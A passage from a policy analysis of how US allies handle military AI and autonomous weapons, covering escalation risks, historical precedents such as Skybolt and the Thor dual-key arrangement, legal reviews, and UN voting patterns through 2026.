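A single game cannot show how often a crisis would go this way. Different players might have ignored the lone destroyer. RAND also had no matching game with crewed forces, so nobody can tell whether the same people would have escalated without the machines. Lin-Greenberg's games are better evidence on a narrower question, because he changed one fact and kept everything else the same. Repeating RAND's scenario with and without autonomous weapons, and with Japanese and Korean officials playing their own governments, would show much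 more about allies than another single game.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, warns in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if a government reduces its attacks to show that it wants to talk, a weapon programmed to use every tactical opportunity might respond by advancing. Laird also imagines NATO drone swarms attacking air defences in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, during a war in the Baltics. Moscow uses some of the same radars and command posts to protect its nuclear forces, so it could mistake the attack for an attempt to destroy them. The patron would then face the nuclear risk that already makes allies doubt its promise to defend them.

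### Entrapment at machine speed

An ally's own autonomous weapon might start the exchange. Burak Oktenli, writing in Global Security Review in July 2026, calls this "entrapment at machine speed". If a Japanese uncrewed boat fired on a Chinese vessel, the United States could be drawn into a crisis it had no chance to prevent. Oktenli also fears that adversaries would probe the differences between allies' rules. China and Russia already test allied responses with ships and aircraft, but the responses of machines that follow fixed rules may be easier to predict than those of human captains.

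The boat's attack would not necessarily lead to a wider war, because a patron does not have to treat its ally's mistake as its own. Washington could condemn the attack, offer compensation or keep its forces out. Research on American alliances has found no case of an emboldened ally dragging the United States into war, though that record mostly predates autonomous weapons. The danger is greater if the adversary cannot tell who gave the order. Beijing might mistake an attack by a Japanese boat that ran American software and used American satellite data for part of an American attack.

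Existing consultation procedures were not designed for decisions that must be made in seconds. In late December 2024, the United States and Japan announced their first guidelines on extended deterrence, to strengthen their procedures for consultation and communication and their public messages to adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Japan, U.S. Announce Guidelines to Deepen Extended Deterrence* (2025). The two governments have kept the details secret, but The Japan News' *Japan, US to communicate on possible use of nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that they had agreed to communicate about a possible American use of nuclear weapons in a crisis. Ministers might have hours or days for that conversation, but they could not hold it in the 50 seconds before an uncrewed boat opens fire.

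Oktenli wants the allies to add an annex on autonomous weapons to such guidelines. It would settle in advance how they tell each other about an engagement, review it and, where necessary, pull back from it. Unlike the public profiles of firing rules that he also proposes, an annex could stay secret, as the nuclear guidelines have. It would also let Japan object to an American rule, or the United States to a Japanese one, years before the rule mattered, when a dispute would do less harm.

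Oktenli says that credibility now requires "legibility", meaning that allies and adversaries can understand when the machines will and won't fire. That is right for allies, but for an adversary it depends on which rule it learns. It is useful for China to know that allied boats will not attack a ship that keeps its distance, but less useful for the alliance if China also knows exactly how close its ships can come.

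A patron may avoid some of these problems by not using its autonomous weapons. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully see how advanced AI models reach their decisions. If Beijing reaches the same conclusion, those weapons will do little to deter a blockade, however well they would work against an invasion.

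### Does selling arms reassure?

Cooper, Yarhi-Milo and Lanoszka (2017), in *How can Donald Trump reassure nervous U.S. allies?*, recommended supplying weapons because arms make an ally stronger, ease its fear of abandonment, and attract less attention than a troop deployment or a new treaty. They suggested that if Trump sought better relations with Russia, he could send air and ground defences to the Baltic states to reassure them. They pointed out that Washington had armed Saudi Arabia after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Taiwan after recognising Beijing.

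These examples would not reassure everyone. In each, the patron was improving relations with the main enemy of its ally or partner and sent weapons to compensate. The arms did help Taiwan, but they came as its treaty was ending. An outmatched ally can expect weapons both from a patron that intends to fight beside it and from one that hopes it will manage alone, so it can learn little about its patron's intentions from the sale alone.

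The details of a sale may reveal whether the patron plans to stay. Smith's work on arms transfers implies that a patron has a reason to supply weapons the ally can run by itself if it plans to leave. A patron that plans to stay, or at least to keep control, can supply a service that depends on its own satellites and staff. An ally that asks for full independence from American servers and gets it might therefore wonder whether the United States is preparing to leave. The ally would learn more from what happens alongside the sale, because American officers moving into a shared headquarters, or war plans that assume both armies will use the same system, are harder to explain as preparations to leave.

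No experiment seems to have tested how supplying military AI affects the credibility of a security guarantee. A researcher could ask allied officials to judge the same patron's guarantee in different scenarios. The patron would offer a self-contained targeting system, a remote service or nothing, and its troops would either stay or leave.

### Does a cutoff predict abandonment?

A cutoff is evidence that a patron would abandon its ally in war only to the extent that such a patron is more likely to impose one than a patron that would fight. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the ally starts by believing there is a 10 per cent chance that its patron would stay out of a war, and then observes one event.

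| Event | Chance if the patron would fight | Chance if it would stay out | Ally's new estimate that it would stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms sale to an outmatched ally** | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| **Export order covering all foreigners** | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Cutoff aimed at this ally in a dispute** | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| **Withdrawal of the patron's troops** | 2% | 30% | 62.5% |

The June 2026 order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models belongs near the second row. It alarmed anyone who relied on the models, but it applied to every ally and was unrelated to any war. A company's own decision, such as Microsoft's in Israel, is also poor evidence of what the patron's government would do. The American intelligence pause of March 2025 is closer to the third row, because the president imposed it to pressure one country at war. If nobody can find out who ordered a cutoff, as with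 the Starshield limits, the ally cannot tell which row applies.

A rise from 10 to 25 per cent in the chance that the patron stays out would matter more to the ally than to the adversary. The adversary would still face a 75 per cent chance of war with the patron, far above the 5 per cent that Denis Healey thought was enough to deter the Russians. The ally's confidence would fall from 90 to 75 per cent, further below the 95 per cent he thought it needed. A cutoff could therefore push an ally towards weapons of its own without tempting anyone to attack it. CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) blames the Trump administration's open re-examination of its alliances for a similar loss of faith, and says that Japan, South Korea and Ukraine now treat nuclear weapons of their own as a legitimate option.

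A cutoff can also make abandonment more likely, even if it wasn't a sign that the patron already meant to abandon the ally. An ally that has lost its targeting data will fight worse, so rescuing it will require more from the patron, and an undecided president might then stay out.

The recent cases cannot show how strong the link is, because none involved a treaty ally under attack. Measuring it would require cases in which a patron cut off a treaty ally's technology and later had to decide whether to defend that ally. Past arms embargoes may include a few, though a patron has months to reverse an embargo on aircraft parts and might not have that long after cutting off a targeting service.

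## How allies handled earlier weapons controlled by a patron

Recent AI cases are few, but since the 1950s American allies have depended on weapons that Washington controlled. Britain lost a missile it had counted on, and several governments shared control of nuclear weapons on their soil. West Germany bargained over hosting the neutron bomb, and many allies renounced landmines and cluster munitions that American forces kept.

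### Skybolt and Polaris

In 1960 Britain gave up Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, after spending about £60 million on it. Britain agreed instead to buy Skybolt, an American missile that its bombers could launch from a distance without flying through Soviet air defences. The official record in Foreign Relations of the United States (1962) shows that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had told President Eisenhower he would drop Blue Streak if he could get a replacement. Eisenhower asked for a submarine base in return, and Britain gave him Holy Loch in Scotland.

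In September 1962 American officials assured Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, that their plans still assumed delivery of the Skybolt missile. Thorneycroft later told Parliament that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had informed him in early November that the missile's future was under review (Hansard, 1962). About six weeks after that, at a meeting in Nassau, President Kennedy told Prime Minister Macmillan that he had decided to cancel production for American forces.

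Skybolt was late and over budget, and McNamara expected only 20 to 30 per cent operational reliability. But Britain had no other missiles, and Kennedy conceded in the talks, recorded in the State Department's *Skybolt* (1962), that the United States would have continued with Skybolt if it had not had others.

Some members of Parliament suspected that Washington wanted to end Britain's independent nuclear force. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) gives that suspicion only limited support. McNamara planned to offer Britain three choices: finish Skybolt at its own expense, adapt the American Hound Dog missile, or join a multilateral force. He also considered offering a more modern missile, such as the submarine-launched Polaris, if Britain agreed to put it under a multilateral arrangement. American officials saw a chance to gain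 more say over British weapons, but as far as these records show, they did not cancel Skybolt to disarm Britain.

At Nassau, Kennedy improved his offer by proposing to pay half the remaining cost of Skybolt. Macmillan refused because he doubted the missile would work. He also turned down Hound Dog, which would have left British bombers with only eighteen inches of clearance at take-off. He wanted Polaris, and warned that Britain might otherwise build its own submarines and missiles, which would cause a deep rift with Washington.

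The *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (Kennedy, 1962) committed the United States to supplying Britain with Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain would build the warheads and submarines and assign them to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The submarines began patrols in 1968.

Britain ended up with a better weapon than the one it had lost. Macmillan still admitted to Kennedy that he had been wrong to abandon the British missile, and Britain was lucky that Washington had a better missile to spare and a president who valued the relationship. The deal may also have hurt Britain's application to join the Common Market. Macmillan had predicted that it would have no effect, but President de Gaulle vetoed the application less than four weeks later and cited the Nassau deal, though he had other reasons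 too.

A defence ministry that plans its targeting around an American company's next AI model takes a similar risk. Even without a quarrel with the ally, the company may drop the model because it is too expensive or because something better has come along. The ministry can reduce the risk by checking whether American forces rely on the same product and have no substitute. According to Kennedy, Skybolt would have survived if American forces had depended on it in this way.

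The exception for supreme national interests would be much less useful in an AI contract. Britain could act on it because British crews had the missiles and warheads aboard their own submarines, even though Britain relied on long-term American support. The supplier of a remotely hosted model could shut it off during the emergency the exception was written for. Britain also had years to replace Skybolt, because its bombers could keep flying with the weapons they already had.

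### Two keys for one missile

While Britain waited for Skybolt, it operated American missiles that it could not fire alone. Under a February 1958 agreement, the Royal Air Force received 60 Thor missiles, but American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads. The agreement made launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two governments".

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles. Orders came down separate British and American chains of command. At the launch site, a British officer turned a key to start the launch sequence, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Neither government was supposed to be able to fire without the other.

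The two-key hardware was not perfect. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Another officer recalled that working out how to get around the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think that British crews might have been able to arm a missile without permission, but that the Americans could hardly have fired one over British objections, because only one American took part in each launch. Britain's veto was stronger than America's because British personnel ran the site.

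The two governments also weakened their original safeguards to save time. They first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles. Getting a Thor ready would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, it would take 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 they decided to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, received a warning that the only real American control left was one of the firing keys.

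Other NATO countries took part in nuclear sharing, in which a state without its own nuclear weapons provides aircraft or launchers that could deliver an ally's weapons in a war. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments accepted the weapons without even asking when or how the United States might use them.

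American control over shared nuclear weapons was also weaker than it looked. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) recounts that a congressional committee investigated in 1960 and found that in many cases the controls existed mostly in theory. Some allies could have launched weapons on their own, especially from aircraft on quick-reaction alert.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the advice of his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner thought the locks would stop a deranged individual and deter troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, but he did not think they could fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group. Commanders could keep the combination at any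 level, and if they gave it to the American custodian in the field, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before but no better controlled.

The arrangements gave host governments different ways to stop a launch:

| Arrangement | Who operates the missile or aircraft | Who holds the warhead | How the host can prevent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thor in Britain, 1959–63** | Britain | United States | Refuse to turn its key |
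| **Bombs for Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft** | The host | United States | Refuse to fly the mission |
| **Bombs at Incirlik, Turkey** | United States | United States | Refuse to let American aircraft in |
| **Cruise missiles in Britain, 1980s** | United States | United States | Rely on a political agreement |

Britain accepted American cruise missiles without a key of its own, although it had held one for the earlier Thor missiles. Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine explained in Hansard (1983) that Britain had owned and operated Thor, whereas the United States would own and operate the cruise missiles under arrangements for joint control. Those arrangements were long-standing. *A matter of joint decision* describes a secret 1958 agreement on how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. Later prime ministers and presidents kept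 renewing it.

An agreement to consult may fail when it is needed. In 1962 NATO members accepted that the United States would consult them before using nuclear weapons only if there was time. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the head of Britain's bomber force, Sir Kenneth Cross, tried to telephone the Air Ministry and the American strategic command. He later said that nobody answered until the crisis was over. The evidence conflicts, because one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact, but Cross's account shows why a government would want a physical key as well as a promise to consult.

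In a similar argument between Russia and Belarus, President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in 2023 that he had a veto over Russian nuclear weapons on Belarusian soil. Kristensen and colleagues found it unclear how much influence he had, and thought it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch the weapons independently.

Allies that host nuclear weapons know that their patron can keep them from using those weapons. NATO (2026) states openly that the United States has "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. But an ally that buys a targeting system expects to use it whenever it likes, so a hidden way for the patron to disable it would be a betrayal. A dual-key arrangement, which requires both states' consent to use a weapon, would not solve this problem. It lets the ally block the patron from using the weapon, but the ally still cannot use it if the patron refuses.

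A dual key could still be useful for AI if allies applied it to a small number of important decisions. Suppose software proposes 5,000 targets a day, and an officer from each of two governments needs two minutes to check each one. Each government would need about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. More officers would not help if a boat will reach a ship in three minutes, because the two governments would not have time to discuss it.

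The two governments could instead use their keys to decide when and where a weapon may operate autonomously. They could also require both keys for updates, which can change what a weapon attacks after an ally has approved it. Engineers can design a system to reject updates without digital signatures from both governments. The ally's signature would mean very little unless its own people tested each version.

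The history of Thor also shows how such safeguards can be weakened. Its operators kept the two-key requirement but stopped keeping warheads separate from missiles when doing so threatened their ability to respond. Governments that require two approvals for an autonomous mode may come under the same pressure to approve it in advance, for the whole theatre and for as long as the crisis lasts.

### When a patron makes an ally give up a weapon

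Some allies that hosted a patron's nuclear weapons also wanted their own. West Germany had American troops, a defense treaty and nuclear weapons on its soil, yet from the mid-1950s its leaders were interested in building a bomb. This case counts against the common view that a strong security guarantee removes an ally's reason to build nuclear weapons.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon an ally to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally in danger can never be sure that the patron's protection will last, so even a generous promise leaves it wanting insurance. The patron therefore has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally continues, while assuring the ally that the protection will stay if it stops. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the patron militarily. West Germany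 relied heavily on the United States, and in Gerzhoy's account American threats and assurances together made it give up its nuclear ambitions by 1969.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the West German evidence convincing. Citing Gerzhoy's count, he adds that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. But he thinks the theory does not specify what would reassure an ally. West Germany became interested in having its own nuclear weapons again when President Johnson dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, although American troops were still in the country. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes if they can expect their patron to stop them. He suggests that Washington had no reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint until the 1970s.

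Alexander Lanoszka, who helped develop the theory of the patron's dilemma, compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea in his book *Atomic Assurance*. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka concludes that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its patron does more to halt a nuclear programme than threats do. The effects of reliance and threats are hard to separate in West Germany, which relied on the United States both economically and technologically.

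Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, fits Lanoszka's view better. In 2019 American officials warned allies that they might receive less American intelligence if they put Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. Britain still gave the company a limited role in January 2020. It reversed that decision in July, after new American export controls cut Huawei off from important chip technology and made its future equipment less dependable. A phone network is not a weapon, but the United States could put similar pressure on an ally that chose a Chinese AI supplier.

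Gerzhoy's condition implies that each American AI system an ally buys but cannot run alone makes it more dependent militarily, and so easier to coerce about other things. However, a threat to abandon the ally may be less believable over AI than over nuclear weapons. A patron might leave an ally over a nuclear bomb, but few governments would expect it to abandon a treaty over a targeting program. It would more likely threaten to withhold software or data. It would also find a forbidden AI project harder to detect, since writing software does not require a reactor or an enrichment plant.

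### The neutron bomb

West Germany's next nuclear weapons dispute was over the neutron bomb, which Washington wanted the country to host. The neutron bomb, or enhanced-radiation warhead, produces less blast and more radiation than an ordinary nuclear weapon of similar purpose. NATO planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews while destroying fewer German towns. After American newspapers revealed the project in June 1977, many Europeans saw it as a weapon that killed people and spared property, and part of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's party turned against it.

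President Carter did not want to produce the warhead unless European governments first agreed to take it. Schmidt was unwilling to ask for it and held that the United States alone should decide on production. He would accept deployment only if NATO first offered to give up the weapon in return for Soviet concessions and that offer failed, and only if at least one other country on the European mainland also hosted it. He set the last condition because he did not want West Germany to be the only target for Soviet pressure.

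By March 1978 diplomats had drafted a compromise. The United States would announce production and offer Moscow a deal, and the allies would support deployment about two years later if Moscow refused. Carter then cancelled the NATO meeting meant to approve the compromise, and on 7 April he announced that he was deferring production. Schmidt had defended an unpopular weapon at home only for Carter to withdraw it, while Carter thought the Europeans had left him to take the blame. Both had reason to complain, since each had been waiting for the other to accept responsibility first.

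President Reagan ordered production of the warheads in 1981, but the United States kept them at home. The allies had by then handled their next nuclear decision more carefully. In 1979 NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles while offering to negotiate with the Soviet Union about them, and five countries agreed to host them. This met Schmidt's demand that West Germany not host them alone.

An ally could set similar conditions for an autonomous weapon, such as refusing to field it until a neighbour does or until arms control talks have failed. It should also get the patron to commit publicly before the ally's ministers defend the weapon in parliament. In 1978 the allies could refuse before any warhead arrived, but the makers of an armed drone could add automatic target selection to a machine that an ally already has. A condition on where and when weapons arrive would not cover that change,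 so the ally would have to attach its condition to the function itself.

Carter's demand for a European request also gave the allies some influence over whether the warhead was built. They have much less influence over whether a frontier model is built, because American companies make these models for customers worldwide and will do so whether or not a European army wants one.

### Renouncing weapons the patron keeps

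Many allies have banned weapons that the United States keeps. The 1997 landmine treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States stayed out, partly because it wanted an exception for the defence of South Korea, but every other NATO member eventually joined. In 2008 many of them also joined a treaty banning cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode and later kill civilians.

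Both treaties also forbid members to assist anyone in a banned activity, which could have made it illegal to fight alongside the United States. Several allies declared that merely taking part in a joint operation did not count as assistance under the mine treaty, while the negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty addressed joint operations in the text itself.

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members cooperate militarily with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly request their use when they have exclusive control over the choice of munition. A British officer under fire could therefore call for American air support, and the American pilot could choose what to drop. The article also obliges members to encourage other states to join the treaty and to make their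 best efforts to discourage those states from using the weapons.

Campaigners and some governments still disagree about what the rule allows. Campaigners say it does not excuse deliberate help, while some governments let foreign forces store or move cluster munitions on their territory. From 2023 the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine, reportedly including some from an American depot in Germany, which is a party to the treaty.

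If governments ever agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons, a similar article could let an ally ban them without leaving its alliance. But the test of who chose the weapon would be harder to apply. With cluster munitions, one person asks for support and another picks a bomb, whereas in a network of weapons a Dutch radar might send a contact straight to an American drone, which attacks it without anyone requesting support. A useful rule for AI would have to define when supplying data counts as assistance. Inspectors would also have trouble telling whether a weapon was banned, because a supervised drone and an autonomous one can look identical.

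Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Their governments said they needed every available means of defence against Russia, which borders all five, never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in both treaties, so proximity alone does not explain the withdrawals.

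A member of the landmine treaty can normally leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The five governments avoided this restriction by leaving in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

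These withdrawals suggest that an ally might abandon a ban on autonomous weapons if danger rose sharply, even if it had joined the ban sincerely. Such a ban would also be easier to reverse than the ban on landmines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the landmine treaty and has to make or buy new ones. An army that had only disabled its drones' autonomous mode might restore it within hours. But if the supplier had removed the mode from the software, the army would have to ask for it back, and the supplier's government could refuse.

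## When allies limit or refuse military AI

A government that feels threatened may return to one weapon and still want limits on another. The five NATO members that left the landmine treaty all did so because of Russia. Yet when the UN General Assembly called in December 2025 for further work on rules for autonomous weapons, none of the five voted against and only Poland among them abstained.

Governments may hold back from military AI because they think a system would break the law, object in principle to machines killing people, worry about voters or coalition partners, or fear that a machine will start a war. The reason affects what would change their minds. Better test results could satisfy a lawyer but not a minister who objects in principle. A minister who fears escalation might accept an autonomous weapon around an air base at home and refuse the same weapon in disputed waters.

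### Legal review before purchase

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state first studies the weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. An ally cannot rely on the American review alone, because it may have joined treaties that the United States has not.

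Legal reviewers can mostly judge a rifle by the weapon itself, but an autonomous weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another because its ability to tell soldiers from civilians depends on what else is nearby. Reviewers can therefore approve it with conditions, such as using it only at sea, only against certain types of ship, and for no more than an hour at a time.

To be 95 per cent confident that a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters, reviewers would need about 3,000 test encounters without a mistake. Strictly speaking, they would need as many again after each relevant update. A small ally that has bought a few hundred drones will probably use the manufacturer's data instead of running its own tests.

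Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes decision-support software. A program like Maven does not fire weapons, but it influences what an army attacks. A government that reads the article narrowly could put such a program into service without reviewing it. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn whether a review has stopped a purchase.

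### What five governments have put in writing

| Country | Main public text | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Defence ministry policy of 2022, with more detailed internal rules from 2024 | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| **Netherlands** | Government letter to parliament, 2022 | Weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control |
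| **Germany** | Coalition agreement of 2021 and statements at the UN | Lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control |
| **Japan** | Defence ministry guidelines of June 2025 and statements at the UN | Developing fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| **South Korea** | Mainly statements at the UN and at summits | Little that is specific |

All these governments want people to stay responsible for the use of force, but none of the texts clearly requires a person to approve every shot. In the earlier example of two boats guarding a supply ship, Country A's boat could fire without human approval once a suspicious craft came within three kilometres. This arrangement would probably satisfy the British wording if officers had set the limit carefully, and it might satisfy the Dutch wording, depending on whether "control" has to continue after launch. The German wording is the easiest to satisfy,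 since hardly any weapon is *entirely* outside human control. It also comes from the 2021 agreement of a coalition that left office in 2025.

Under Japan's guidelines, officials first classify a project by risk, then check it against law and policy, and finally examine the technology. But the guidelines cover research and development, so a finished American weapon might not go through the same steps.

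South Korea has published the least and has a heavily armed enemy at its border. In the 2000s a South Korean company built a border sentry gun that could detect intruders by itself, although the military said a person would decide whether to fire. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

The five countries also split over international rules. In 2022, Germany and the Netherlands joined France and other European states in proposing to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023, Britain, Japan and South Korea joined the United States, Australia, Canada and Poland in a rival draft that mostly spelled out what existing law already requires. These alignments do not show who persuaded whom. Britain and South Korea build their own advanced weapons and might have resisted new restrictions even without an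 American ally.

### Parliaments

Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. By long practice, the Bundestag's budget committee must also approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million. These powers let the Bundestag attach conditions to a weapon before the army gets it.

A parliament that reviews only purchases above a certain price can miss an update that adds automatic target selection to drones the army already owns, since the update may cost little or nothing. To decide on such updates, it would have to require a vote on the new function regardless of cost.

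### The patron's operations from allied soil

An ally can refuse to use an AI system and still host American forces that use it. Its influence over that use depends on its agreements with the United States about the bases. Under notes exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Japan before using bases there for combat operations that are not in Japan's defence. Japan's government says the United States has never formally consulted it under this rule. The notes also predate modern software by decades, so if analysts at a base in Japan used Maven to choose targets for aircraft flying from a carrier, the two governments could easily disagree about whether the operation had been launched from Japan.

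Turkey's parliament gave the clearest refusal of recent decades in March 2003, when it failed to approve the deployment of American troops who were to invade Iraq from the north. Washington withdrew an aid offer worth billions of dollars and had to change its invasion plan, but Turkey remained in NATO and American forces stayed at Incirlik air base. A host can evidently refuse a large request without losing the alliance, at least if its territory is as valuable as Turkey's.

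The case closest to military AI concerns Ramstein, an American air base in Germany whose satellite station relays signals between drones and their pilots in the United States. Two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in a 2012 drone strike asked German courts to make the German government act. A court in Münster ruled in 2019 that the government had to check whether the strikes complied with international law. A higher court overturned that ruling in 2020, and the constitutional court rejected the men's complaint in July 2025.

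The constitutional court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty requires a sufficient connection to German authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law. The court did not find such a danger in this case. One mistaken strike would therefore not be enough, but a targeting program that repeated the same unlawful error in hundreds of strikes might be. A plaintiff would still need evidence of how the program worked, which the United States would almost certainly keep secret.

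### How the allies vote at the United Nations

UN votes on autonomous weapons are an unusually good test of whether allies follow the United States, because it changed sides. It voted for the first resolution on the subject, which the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved in November 2023. It voted in favour again in 2024, when the General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3, but voted against in 2025.

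| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2023, committee** | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| **December 2024, full Assembly** | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| **December 2025, full Assembly** | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| **October 2026, probably in committee** | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

When the United States switched to opposing the resolution in 2025, no NATO ally voted with it, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other five opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Votes in favour fell by two, whereas they would have fallen by about 15 if even half of America's 31 NATO allies had joined it. Poland and Turkey abstained, but Turkey had also abstained in 2023, when the United States voted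 in favour.

Belgium and the Philippines, which both have defence treaties with the United States, co-sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Israel, the only close American partner among them, has its own reasons for its vote because it makes and exports such weapons. In 2023 it abstained, while the United States voted in favour.

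The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a separate resolution on military AI in general. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025. Both allies depend on the United States, but they continued with their initiative after Washington turned against it. The full Assembly passed the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5.

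Britain and France voted with the United States in 2025 against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the resolution concerned their own forces. All three governments had already said that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to other parts of the text or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

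These votes commit the allies to little, because Assembly resolutions are not binding and the 2025 text called only for work "with a view to future negotiations". Support for a binding treaty would show more commitment, but the allies are more divided on that. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitoring group linked to the campaign for a treaty, counts 130 states in favour of binding rules. Support is thinner among the 26 states that spoke most in the March 2026 talks in Geneva, of which 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Several of the 26 are American allies with advanced arms industries.

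### A Coruña and Geneva

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 attending countries endorsed its declaration, which says that people remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons and calls for testing, training and clear chains of command. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

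The American refusal is striking because the declaration is not binding. It also makes the pattern in the UN votes harder to interpret. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the text of the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024. Some of the governments that dropped out in 2026 may have followed Washington, though others may have disliked the new text or cared less about a declaration without either of the two leading AI powers.

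The allies' independence matters less in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Their expert group spent years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons under a Dutch chair and agreed on a text in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research counted 70 parties, a majority, willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

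The parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven states that proposed opening treaty negotiations. The others were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding document, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a result within a year.

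After arguing overnight, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). CNA reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction. The United States therefore got much of what it wanted without having to persuade its allies or cast the decisive veto.

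Some observers now favour negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Allies would then have to choose between signing a treaty their patron rejects and staying out of one they say they want. They have avoided that choice so far because the convention works by consensus.

### What the public will accept

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Opposition was 74 per cent in South Korea and 72 per cent in Germany, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the survey, and it covered only the most controversial use of military AI.

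Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about a wider range of uses. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate:

| | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
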